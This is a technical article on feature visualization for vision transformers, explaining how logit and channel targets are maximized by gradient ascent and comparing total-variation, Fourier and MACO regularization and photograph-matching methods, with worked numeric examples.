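# Feature visualization of logits and internal channels in vision transformers

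## Vision transformers, logits, channels and optimized images

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is a method of studying a trained neural network using optimized images. A researcher picks one part of the network, such as the score an image classifier gives to the class "ladybug", and an optimization program changes an image's pixels a little at a time until that part responds strongly. The resulting image ideally shows what the chosen part responds to. The method belongs to interpretability research, the attempt to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

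Most early work on classifiers dealt with convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. Vision transformers (ViTs) are built differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) gave the transformer, by then the standard architecture for text, pieces of an image in place of words. What an optimized image can reveal about a ViT depends on which value the optimization raised and where in the network that value is computed.

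### From pixels to class scores

A common test model is ViT-B/16, the "Base" size of the family, with 86 million parameters and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector of 768 coordinates, called a token. (The input and output sizes match by coincidence; the "Large" model uses 1,024 coordinates.) The model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. It also puts a class token, or CLS, at the front, which starts from the same learned value for every image. So 197 tokens enter the first of 12 blocks.

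Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Tokens exchange information only in the attention layer. For every token, this layer computes a set of weights over all 197 tokens and forms a weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) shows that the sum for the class token splits into one term per patch token. Each term concerns a single patch only in the first block, because in later blocks the patch tokens already contain information from one another.

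The feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It expands the token's 768 coordinates to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero, and projects the result back to 768:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \mathrm{GELU}(z\,W_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The 3,072 coordinates in the middle are the layer's hidden channels. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) describes each channel as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The key is a column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, and its dot product with the token measures how far a certain pattern is present. The value is the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. The layer adds the value to the token in proportion to the channel's activation, which is the only way the channel can affect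 a prediction.

Both kinds of layer add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of language models, call this running vector the residual stream. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the update for one token at layer $l$ as

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

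where $a_{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_l$ that of the feed-forward layer. By the last block, then, the vector of any token is its starting value plus everything that 12 attention layers and 12 feed-forward layers have added to it.

The prediction comes from the class token alone. After a final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard mean and spread, a linear head takes its dot product with one learned weight vector per class. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in this field, there are 1,000 classes, and so the head produces 1,000 numbers:

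$$s_c = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(r^{\mathrm{cls}}_{12}) + b_c$$

The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Vilas and colleagues treat each $w_c$ as a prototype of its class because it encodes the pattern in the class token that favours that class. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the individual heads and feed-forward layers, provided the scaling in the final normalization is held constant. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this additivity to measure how far each component pushes the output towards a convex rather than a concave completion of a shape.

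Although the logit comes from the class token, two experiments indicate that the patch tokens carry most of the information the logit depends on until the final block. Vilas and colleagues applied the linear head to the patch tokens as well, although the model had not been trained to classify from them. In ViT-B/32, which has larger patches than ViT-B/16, 60.73% of the patch tokens in the last block gave the correct class the highest logit. With attention between patch tokens switched off, the share fell to 0.12%. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks of ViT-B/16. The model still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, against 84.20% when intact.

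### Two targets

A logit target is simpler than a channel target. The researcher chooses a class $c$ and maximizes its logit $s_c$, a single number that depends on the whole network.

For a channel target, the researcher chooses a layer and one coordinate of the activation vectors there. That coordinate has a value at every token, so the values need combining into one number. Ghiasi and colleagues add them up over the patches:

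$$a_{l,i}(x) = \sum_{p} A_{l,p,i}(x)$$

Here $A_{l,p,i}$ is coordinate $i$ of the vector for patch $p$ at layer $l$, given the image $x$. It makes sense to treat the values across patches as one unit because the feed-forward layer applies the same weights to every token. *Transformer and Mixer Features*, a web page of worked examples, compares this to a convolutional filter passing over an image. The page also shows images optimized for a single patch, where the resulting patterns mostly stay within that patch's region. Summing over patches removes the tie to a location, but an image that contains a pattern in many places then scores higher than one that contains it once. Some of the tiling in channel images may therefore come from the objective and not from the channel.

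The word "channel" has two meanings in this literature. Ghiasi and colleagues usually use it for the hidden channels of the feed-forward layer, after the GELU. ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of these. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) instead index the model's hidden states and aggregate over all tokens. Judging by their notation, these channels are coordinates of the residual stream, 768 per layer.

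Theory suggests that the choice matters. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Leaving normalization aside, one could rotate it, and rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single residual coordinate therefore need not mean anything. The GELU acts on each hidden channel separately, so a rotation there would change the computation. This makes hidden channels better candidates for interpretation, but each may still not stand for one thing, since a layer may store more features than it has channels (superposition).

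### The objective and the ascent

Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activation of the chosen target, logit or channel, for an image $x$ and a network with weights $\theta$. Feature visualization looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; a(x;\theta)$$

No formula gives the answer directly, so the program climbs towards it. It starts from an image of random noise, runs it through the network, and uses backpropagation to compute how the activation would change with each pixel value. Then it moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

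$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x\, a(x_t;\theta)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the step 1,000 times for each image. The gradients are computed as in training, but they are used to update the image while the weights stay frozen. The procedure works for any network with computable gradients, so it carries over unchanged from convolutional networks to transformers. It may not find the image with the highest activation, because the activation is a non-convex function of the pixels with many peaks, and the peak the ascent reaches can depend on where it starts.

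Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the name "activation maximization" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They fixed the norm of the input and followed the gradient for single units of small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural-image patches of 12 by 12. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to a convolutional network with 1,000 ImageNet classes, maximizing class scores with a penalty on the squared size of the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill, described the range of possible targets in the convolutional network GoogLeNet, from a neuron at one position to a whole layer, and compared ways to keep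 the images legible. Later methods for ViTs build on that article. Ghiasi and colleagues, who had earlier extended class visualization to ViTs, visualized internal channels in 2022 and described direct visualization of ViT features as unexplored until then.

### Why the logit and not the probability

Simonyan and colleagues gave the usual reason for not maximizing the class probability that a classifier reports: it can rise because the scores of the other classes fall. In a classifier with three classes, an image with logits (2, −3, −3) gives the first class a probability of 0.99. Another image, with logits (8, 7, 7), has far more evidence for the first class, yet its probability is only 0.58. Maximizing the probability would favor the first image, which may contain little of that class and nothing that suggests the other two.

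The gradient of the softmax has the same trade-off built into it:

$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla_x s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x s_k\Big)$$

The term $\nabla_x s_c$ raises the target logit. The sum after the minus sign lowers the logits of all classes in proportion to their current probability, so part of every step goes to suppressing competitors. The factor $p_c$ also makes the gradient tiny when the target probability is low. With 1,000 classes and a noise image that favours none of them, $p_c$ is about 0.001. The ascent stalls again when $p_c$ is near 1, because the bracket shrinks towards zero.

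Olah and colleagues raise this second difficulty as a rival explanation: perhaps probabilities give poor images only because the softmax is hard to optimize through. They tried an equivalent objective that should be more tractable, based on the LogSumExp of the logits, and found it no better than the raw probabilities. This counts somewhat against the rival explanation, although they report it as experience and not as a controlled comparison. On the practical question there is little dispute. Simonyan and colleagues also tried the probability and got less distinct images, and Zhu and Cangelosi chose the logit on the same reasoning. (They call the logits the "penultimate layer", a term that other authors often reserve for the vector before the linear head.)

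One weakness of the logit as an objective is that it doesn't account for the scores of other classes. The first class has the same score in the logits (8, 7, 7) and (8, 9, 7), but the model predicts the second class in the latter case. An image with a very high "ladybug" logit can thus have an even higher logit for another beetle. A logit image shows what adds evidence for a class, which may include features that many related classes share. Showing what separates two classes requires a different objective, such as the difference between their logits.

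### Why plain ascent produces noise

The ascent seldom produces a recognizable picture when run exactly as written above. The result is usually an image full of fine, high-frequency patterns, in which the values change sharply from one pixel to the next, but the target still responds to it very strongly.

Part of the reason is the number of pixel values, 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. For small changes, the logit is almost a linear function of the pixels, an approximation that Simonyan and colleagues use for another purpose. Suppose its derivative with respect to each value has an average size of 0.001 (an invented figure), on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the logit then raises it by about 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5. If the other logits stay the same, the odds of the class go up by a factor of 4.5, and a viewer would hardly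 notice the difference. The direction that increases the logit often differs between neighbouring pixels, so the added pattern looks like static. A recognizable change, such as a dark spot, has to move neighbouring pixels together, including those where the derivative points the other way, so it raises the logit less for the same amount of change. Gradient ascent that maximizes only activation therefore does not favour the spot.

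It is less clear why the gradient contains so much fine detail. Olah and colleagues traced some of it to strided convolutions and pooling, which skip across the image at regular intervals and leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the effect. ViT-B/16 has no pooling layers, but its first step is in effect a strided convolution, since it applies the same projection to each non-overlapping 16-by-16-pixel square. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks may classify ordinary photographs partly by high-frequency features that people do not perceive. If so, some of the noise reflects a real property of the model, although a person cannot identify that property by looking at the image.

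Measurements on a ViT suggest that the problem is hard to fix. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made ten logit images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared the images' average frequency spectrum with that of the ImageNet training photographs. The optimized images had much more energy at high frequencies, even though the method used to make them already boosts low frequencies. They did not see the same excess in LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks. Their remedy, MACO, holds the strength of each frequency at its average in natural images.

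These noisy images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. The same ascent produces an adversarial example when one starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, picks a wrong class $t$, and raises its logit while keeping every pixel value within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the original. Using 30 steps of ascent and a penalty that keeps the change smooth, Zhu and Cangelosi made both ViT-B/16 and ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, classify a ladybug as a "monarch butterfly" and a butterfly as a "pineapple". The changes for the ViT formed a visible grid when magnified, which they tentatively attribute to the patches. They also allowed the ViT a larger $\epsilon$, 0.05 against 0.01, and suggest that it may be more robust, but they show only three photographs, too few to support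 a general claim. There is better support for the link between noisy visualizations and adversarial examples. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns appear less often in visualizations of networks that are robust to adversarial examples.

A strong response alone therefore does not show that an optimized image depicts what the target detects in ordinary photographs. In practice, researchers maximize $a(x;\theta) - \lambda R(x)$, where the regularizer $R$ penalizes images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, or they restrict the search in some other way. Either approach also affects how the image looks.

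### The contrast with attribution

Researchers use feature visualization to study what a unit responds to. They use attribution, the other large family of methods for explaining image classifiers, to study which parts of a particular photograph the model's output depended on. Olah and colleagues note that some earlier papers called attribution "feature visualization."

Saliency maps and feature visualization can both start from the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. Simonyan and colleagues compute this gradient at the photograph in a single backward pass and display its size at each pixel. Feature visualization follows the gradient for hundreds of steps and displays the resulting image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead covered portions of the photograph to see which of them mattered for the classification. Such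 maps carry information about location. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects and reached a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge without training on any boxes. The winning entry, which did train on boxes, reached 29.9%.

Fel and colleagues describe saliency maps as showing "where" and optimized images as showing "what". Suppose a model labels a photograph "ladybug" and the saliency map highlights the insect's back. The map doesn't show whether the colour, the spots or the curved outline mattered. An optimized image for the ladybug logit might show red and black spots, which helps answer that question, but because the optimization never involved the photograph, the image cannot establish that the spots decided this particular case. A channel's 196 patch values for a given photograph, arranged as a 14 by 14 grid, form a coarse map of the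 regions that activate it, which partly answers "where" without further computation.

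## Making the image from the model's gradients and simple constraints

Gradient ascent can produce a recognizable image without a second trained model or a particular photograph, but it needs a rule that keeps fine static out of the image. The usual rules rest on general facts about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Ghiasi and colleagues optimize the pixels and penalize roughness. Olah and colleagues describe the image as a sum of waves and optimize those, while Fel and colleagues' MACO optimizes only how the waves line up. Every such rule also excludes some images, so a feature the model responds to may be missing from the optimized image.

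### Pixels with a smoothness penalty

The recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues updates the pixel values directly. To the summed channel activation $a_{l,i}(x)$ it adds a penalty and a set of random changes to the image. The penalty is on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For one colour channel, a common definition is

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

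A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7. A row of four 0s followed by four 1s has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore weighs far more on static than on the outline of an object. The full objective is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{k=1}^{8} \Big[ a_{l,i}(\tau_k(x)) - \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(\tau_k(x)) \Big], \qquad \lambda = 0.00005$$

where each $\tau_k$ is a random transformation of the image. Ghiasi and colleagues print a plus sign in front of $\lambda$. In a maximization a plus sign would reward roughness, while their text describes the term as a penalty, so the method needs the minus sign.

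A transformation has three stages. First, the program shifts the image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically (jitter). ColorShift then multiplies the image by a random factor between 0.37 and 2.72 and adds a random offset between −1 and 1 to each colour channel. Finally, the program adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation that falls linearly from 0.5 at the start of the run to 0 at the end.

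Ghiasi and colleagues call the last stage "Gaussian smoothing", although it makes the image itself rougher. It does smooth the activation as a function of the image. Over many draws of noise with standard deviation $s$, the ascent in effect maximizes the average

$$\bar a_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,s^2 I)}\big[a(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

Some high activations are narrow peaks, where a tiny change to the pixels eliminates the response. Averaging flattens these peaks but preserves the broad ones. The early steps therefore lead towards patterns that persist under heavy noise, and the later steps can add finer detail as the noise decreases.

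At each of 400 steps, the program makes eight copies of the current image, applies a new transformation to each and combines their gradients. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each pixel's step to its recent gradients, then updates the image. Its learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve. Its two decay rates are 0.5 and 0.99, and because the first is low, the running average of the gradient covers only about the last two steps. An image takes at most 90 seconds on one consumer graphics card, which made it practical to visualize channels in dozens of ViT variants.

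The total-variation penalty discourages the dense fine detail of gravel, fur and wire mesh along with the static. Both Olah and colleagues and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warn that penalties on high frequencies also suppress real edges. Blurring the image after every step, an alternative to the penalty, has the same drawback. A blur multiplies each wave in the image by a factor that shrinks as the wave gets finer, which is equivalent to penalizing the wave's squared strength more at higher frequencies. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better.

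The random transformations favour patterns that activate the channel under many conditions. In ViT-B/16, a jitter of 32 pixels spans two patches, so a pattern has to work however the patch grid cuts it, which discourages static that depends on exact alignment with the grid. But ViTs also have position embeddings, so a channel could in principle respond to blue only near the top of an image. Jitter and the sum over patches both make this dependence on position harder to see. ColorShift may also make it harder to see that a channel responds to one exact shade, and heavy noise early in the run obscures faint patterns.

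The recipe also needs a suitable target. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied it to the keys, queries and values, the vectors from which an attention layer computes its weights and sums, high-frequency patterns still dominated the images.

### Waves instead of pixels

The two-dimensional Fourier transform, written $\mathcal{F}$, expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of soft parallel stripes with its own direction and frequency, the number of cycles across the image. Its magnitude is its strength, and its phase determines where the bright stripes fall. The textbook chapter *Advanced Image Representation* explains that the magnitudes show whether broad smooth areas or fine details are prominent, and the phases show how the patterns are arranged.

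In photographs, the low-frequency waves are much stronger than the high-frequency ones. Olah and colleagues build this fact into the coordinates of the search. Instead of pixel values, the program updates a complex number $z_f$ for each wave $f$, and it computes the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each wave's value in $z$ by its fixed weight in $w$. The weights are large for low frequencies and small for high ones. With suitable weights, the image has roughly the frequency balance of a photograph when the values of $z$ are all about the same size.

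It may seem odd that a change of coordinates affects the result, since every image that was available before is still available and has the same activation. The difference lies in the steps. Let $\hat g_f$ be the component of the pixel gradient that belongs to wave $f$. The weight enters once when the program computes the gradient for $z_f$, and again when the change in $z_f$ alters the image. Up to a constant, plain gradient ascent therefore changes each wave in the image by

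$$\Delta \hat x_f = \eta\, w_f^2\, \hat g_f$$

If $w_f = 1/f$, the same gradient changes the amplitude of a wave with 100 cycles across the image 10,000 times less than that of a wave with one cycle. Adam makes the steps in $z$ more equal, so the ratio is closer to 100. Broad shapes form first, and the ascent may reach a different peak than it would in pixel coordinates. In optimization, rescaling the coordinates this way is called preconditioning.

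Olah and colleagues leave open whether preconditioning acts as a regularizer or only speeds up the search. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was approaching a similar result very slowly. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer turned off. They found the preconditioned images much better but caution that differing hyperparameters make a fair comparison hard.

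Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix $C$ as $LL^{\top}$, to find uncorrelated colour coordinates. If $u$ holds these coordinates, the colour of a pixel is $Lu$. Independent changes in $u$ then produce the colour combinations that are common in photographs, so this method already uses some information from real images.

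Their full procedure runs Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, jitters it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5% in either direction, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, jitters it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. These transformations are gentler than those of Ghiasi and colleagues, who don't rotate or rescale the image but shift it much further and add strong noise.

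The weights introduce their own bias. Fine detail appears late, so a short run can leave it out even when the target responds to it. The researcher must also choose how steeply the weights fall. In Serre Lab's *Horama*, a software library that contains the official PyTorch code for MACO and a version of the Fourier method, the default exponent for this decay is 1.5, and according to its documentation, the exponent strongly affects the look of the image. If $w_f = f^{-p}$, raising $p$ from 1 to 1.5 makes a wave with 100 cycles a further ten times weaker relative to a wave with one cycle, so a smoother image may only reflect a larger exponent.

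Zhu and Cangelosi use Fourier coordinates for ViT-B/16 and write that the formulation inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts, but their pseudocode contains no weights $w$. Without weights, the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, apart from a constant scale, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path in rotated coordinates as in the original ones. If their images are smoother than images from pixel ascent, the cause must be the random jitter, scaling and rotation, an optimizer other than plain ascent, or weights that the pseudocode omits.

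### Why the Fourier recipe struggles on a ViT

Fel and colleagues measured an excess of high frequencies in ViT logit images made with this recipe and its weights. They add that deeper models generally need more and stronger transformations. Olah and colleagues' approach needed about a dozen for a network like VGG, and Fel and colleagues say no number of them is enough for modern architectures.

They tentatively suggest that the boost to low frequencies stops working when a model is too deep. The evidence does not isolate depth, because a ViT differs from LeNet and VGG in many other ways. The formula for the steps suggests how the boost could fail in any network. Small weights slow the growth of high-frequency waves but don't limit how large they can get. If the gradient for a high-frequency wave points the same way at every step, while the gradients for low-frequency waves keep changing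 direction, the high-frequency wave keeps growing and eventually dominates. Olah and colleagues had already noted that high frequencies can still form when the gradient consistently favours them.

Ghiasi and colleagues removed high frequencies from ImageNet test images and found that ViTs lost much less accuracy than convolutional ResNets. The excess of high frequencies in optimized images therefore does not mean that a ViT relies on fine detail to classify photographs. A fine pattern can raise a logit strongly when the optimization makes it strong, but contribute little to ordinary predictions because photographs contain so little of it. This is a reason to limit high frequencies when the aim is to learn how the model handles photographs.

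### What phase carries

MACO sets such a limit by fixing the magnitude of every wave and leaving only the phases free. A signal of four numbers shows what this allows and what it rules out. Its Fourier coefficients are

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{3} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/4}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

The coefficient $X_0$ is the sum of the values, $X_2$ measures the fastest alternation, and $X_1$ and $X_3$ together describe one slow wave.

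| Signal | Description | Coefficients | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | spike in first place | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | spike in second place | (1, −i, −1, i) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (½, ½, −½, ½) | dip in third place | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | flat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| (½, −½, ½, −½) | stripes | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

The two spikes have identical magnitudes. Their phases are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −π/2, π, π/2), so their difference in position comes entirely from phase. The third signal has the same magnitudes but a different shape, because phase also determines where the waves reinforce one another and where they cancel. In an image, waves whose crests coincide along a line form an edge.

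Fel and colleagues cite experiments on human vision to support the claim that people recognize objects by phase and not by magnitude. If so, a search over phases alone can still produce recognizable objects. But changing only the phases cannot turn a spike into the flat signal or the stripes in the last two rows of the table, even though they all have the same total energy.

### MACO step by step

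Fel and colleagues write each Fourier coefficient in polar form, $z = r e^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$. They set $r$ to the average magnitude over a set of natural images $\mathcal{D}$, such as ImageNet, and optimize $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

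The random transformation $\tau$ adds uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the image, cuts out a random crop and resizes it for the model. The relative size of the crop comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.1. The optimizer is NAdam, a variant of Adam with a different form of momentum, at a learning rate of 1.0. In full, the procedure is:

```
 1  r      <- average of |F(x)| over ImageNet photographs   (computed once)
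 2  phi    <- random phases, uniform between -pi and pi
 3  alpha  <- 0 at every pixel
 4  repeat 256 times:
 5      x      <- inverse Fourier transform of r * exp(i * phi)
 6      tau    <- new random noise and crop
 7      score  <- activation of the target for tau(x)
 8      alpha  <- alpha + |gradient of score with respect to x|
 9      phi    <- NAdam step that raises score
10  return the inverse Fourier transform of r * exp(i * phi), and alpha
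```

The target can be a logit or a channel. With a learning rate of 1.0, an early NAdam step can shift a phase by roughly one radian, about a sixth of a full circle, so the image changes quickly at first.

Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimize. One colour channel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixel values. Its Fourier form has about 25,000 magnitudes and as many phases, because the coefficients of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs. MACO also has no penalty weight $\lambda$, since every image it can produce satisfies the constraint exactly. Fel and colleagues report that MACO images received better automatic scores than Fourier images, and that a user study also favoured MACO.

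MACO still takes one statistic from real images, their average spectrum, which gives the usual strength of each wave but discards all phases. A picture with these magnitudes and random phases looks like cloud, without objects, so any beak or wheel in a MACO image must come from the phases, which the model's gradients determine. This is a good reason to consider MACO less biased than a method that draws on whole photographs. The spectrum should come from the kind of images the model classifies, though, because using the average ImageNet spectrum for an X-ray classifier would impose the frequency balance of a different kind of image.

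Software versions of MACO differ in their other settings. DEEL-AI's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* documents the version in Xplique, a TensorFlow toolbox. The defaults in Xplique and the PyTorch library compare with the published settings as follows.

| Setting | Fel and colleagues | DEEL-AI | Serre Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 256 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Image width in pixels | 512 | 512 | 1,000 |
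| Crop size relative to image | 25% on average | 50%, falling to 5% | 20–25% |
| Noise setting | uniform, ±0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

DEEL-AI's version uses 32 crops per step and Serre Lab's uses six. According to DEEL-AI, more crops make the result more stable but the run slower. The crop size matters more for interpretation. In Serre Lab's version, a crop is 200 to 250 pixels wide, close to the 224 pixels that a typical ViT takes as input. The finished image is four or five times as wide, and the model never processes it as a whole during the optimization. By the end of a run with DEEL-AI's defaults, a crop is only about 26 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image and is enlarged almost ninefold for a model with 224-pixel input, so the last steps can shape only local detail.

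Small crops also encourage repetition. The objective is averaged over crops, so an image scores well if nearly every crop contains something that activates the target. A single large object can score lower than many small copies, because each crop shows only a fragment of it. *VITAL* (2025) describes the images of most existing methods, including MACO and the Fourier recipe, as highly repetitive, with comparisons on ResNet50 and on ViT-L-32, a larger ViT with 32-pixel patches. This judgement was made by eye, by researchers promoting a rival method. It also suggests that crops are not the only cause, since the Fourier recipe of Olah and colleagues repeats patterns without cropping to small regions. Whatever the cause, ten copies of a beak in a MACO image are poor evidence that the model counts beaks or responds more strongly to flocks.

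### The transparency map

Some parts of an optimized image are unimportant to the target. MACO makes this problem worse in one respect, because its fixed magnitudes also fix the image's total energy. Even when one small pattern is enough for the target, the remaining energy must appear somewhere in the image. Fel and colleagues warn that unimportant elements make images hard to read and can encourage confirmation bias, because viewers may seize on a shape that happens to match their expectations.

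Their remedy is the array `alpha` in the pseudocode. To update the phases, backpropagation has to pass through the image:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}$$

The first factor is the gradient with respect to the pixels, which the program has already computed and only needs to store. The program adds up the gradient's absolute value at each pixel over all steps, then makes pixels with low totals transparent. Fel and colleagues compare this procedure to SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages gradients over several noisy copies of a photograph.

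The map thus applies attribution to the optimized image and shares some of attribution's weaknesses. A gradient measures how much the activation would change if a pixel changed, not how much the pixel contributes to the activation. The total also includes gradients from the first steps, when the image was still close to cloud. Cropping can add a bias towards the centre. Suppose that each crop is a quarter of the image wide and is placed uniformly at random within the image. A pixel at the centre then falls inside one crop in nine on average, while a pixel in the extreme corner almost never does. Low visibility near the border may therefore reflect the sampling of crops rather than the model. The map also leaves the pixels unchanged, so it can hide filler that the magnitude constraint produced but cannot restore a pattern that the constraint ruled out.

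### What a fixed spectrum rules out

The four-number signals make it possible to work out how MACO could mislead. Take a detector for stripes with the activation

$$a(x) = x_0 - x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = X_2$$

Among signals with a total energy of 1, the stripes (½, −½, ½, −½) give the highest activation, which is 2. If every Fourier magnitude is fixed at 1, the highest possible activation is 1, which the spike (1, 0, 0, 0) reaches. The optimization could return the spike, and a researcher would then mistake the stripe detector for a spot detector. The distortion should be milder in a full-size image, which has thousands of waves, because several waves of similar frequency can combine into a local patch of stripes. Regular stripes across the whole image are still impossible, because they would concentrate the energy in a few waves.

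For a similar reason, MACO cannot produce plain surfaces. A clear sky or a sheet of white paper has almost no energy outside the lowest frequencies, but a MACO image must contain every frequency at its average strength. Fixed magnitudes also give all images the same overall contrast, so the method cannot show that a channel responds most to low-contrast scenes such as fog. Few real photographs match the average spectrum that MACO imposes, so it excludes many natural images as well as unnatural ones.

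The constraint matters most when a researcher is looking for faults in a model. Fel and colleagues concede that revealing some features, including spurious ones, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum, and that such images might score worse on their own quality measures. Suppose many training photographs of one animal class carry a faint, regular watermark, with its energy at a few high frequencies, and a ViT has learned to use it. Pixel ascent without a penalty could amplify those frequencies, although they might be hard to distinguish from the noise. A total-variation penalty would discourage them, and Fourier weights would slow their growth. MACO could align their phases but could not make them stronger than in an average photograph, so the image for that class might show a plausible animal and little trace of the watermark.

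## Making the image with the help of real photographs or a generative model

MACO takes only an average spectrum from real images, and its results can still be hard to recognize. More detailed information about what photographs look like makes it easier to produce recognizable images. Researchers get this information either from a chosen set of photographs or from a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble its training data. However, a viewer can then no longer tell from the image alone what the classifier contributed. For example, if an image for the "ladybug" logit shows the insect on a green leaf, the classifier may respond to leaves, or the generative model may have added the leaf because the ladybugs in its training data often sit on leaves.

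Nguyen and colleagues brought generator networks to feature visualization in 2016. A generator $G$ turns a short vector $z$, called a code, into an image. The ascent changes the code and leaves both networks fixed:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\; a(G(z)), \qquad \nabla_z\, a = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x\, a$$

The matrix $J_G$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. The gradient with respect to the pixels may be as noisy as before, but the multiplication keeps only the part that matches a change the generator can make. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) object in *Diffexplainer* that this confines the search to the kinds of images in the generator's training data, so it can miss classifier biases that those images do not cover.

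### Matching the activations of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer use photographs without a generative model. They change the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as for a set of reference photographs, rather than maximizing the target's activation.

For a logit, the references are 50 random ImageNet training photographs with that class label. For an inner unit, the program cuts the training photographs into small patches, enlarges each patch to the model's input size and ranks the patches by the unit's average activation over positions. It uses the top 50 of these cropped dataset examples as references, with no more than one from each photograph.

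The frozen model then processes the references and the image under construction, which starts as noise. In the ViT experiments, the program compares activations at five places, namely the initial patch projection and a selection of later blocks. It treats each channel separately. Suppose a channel has the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) at three positions of the new image and (1.0, 0.1, 0.4) at three positions of a reference. Sorted, the reference values are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0. The new image has its lowest value in first place, its highest in second and its middle value in third, so the program hands out the sorted reference values in that order:

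$$z = (0.2,\; 0.9,\; 0.5), \qquad t = (0.1,\; 1.0,\; 0.4)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{3}\Big[(0.2-0.1)^2 + (0.9-1.0)^2 + (0.5-0.4)^2\Big] = 0.01$$

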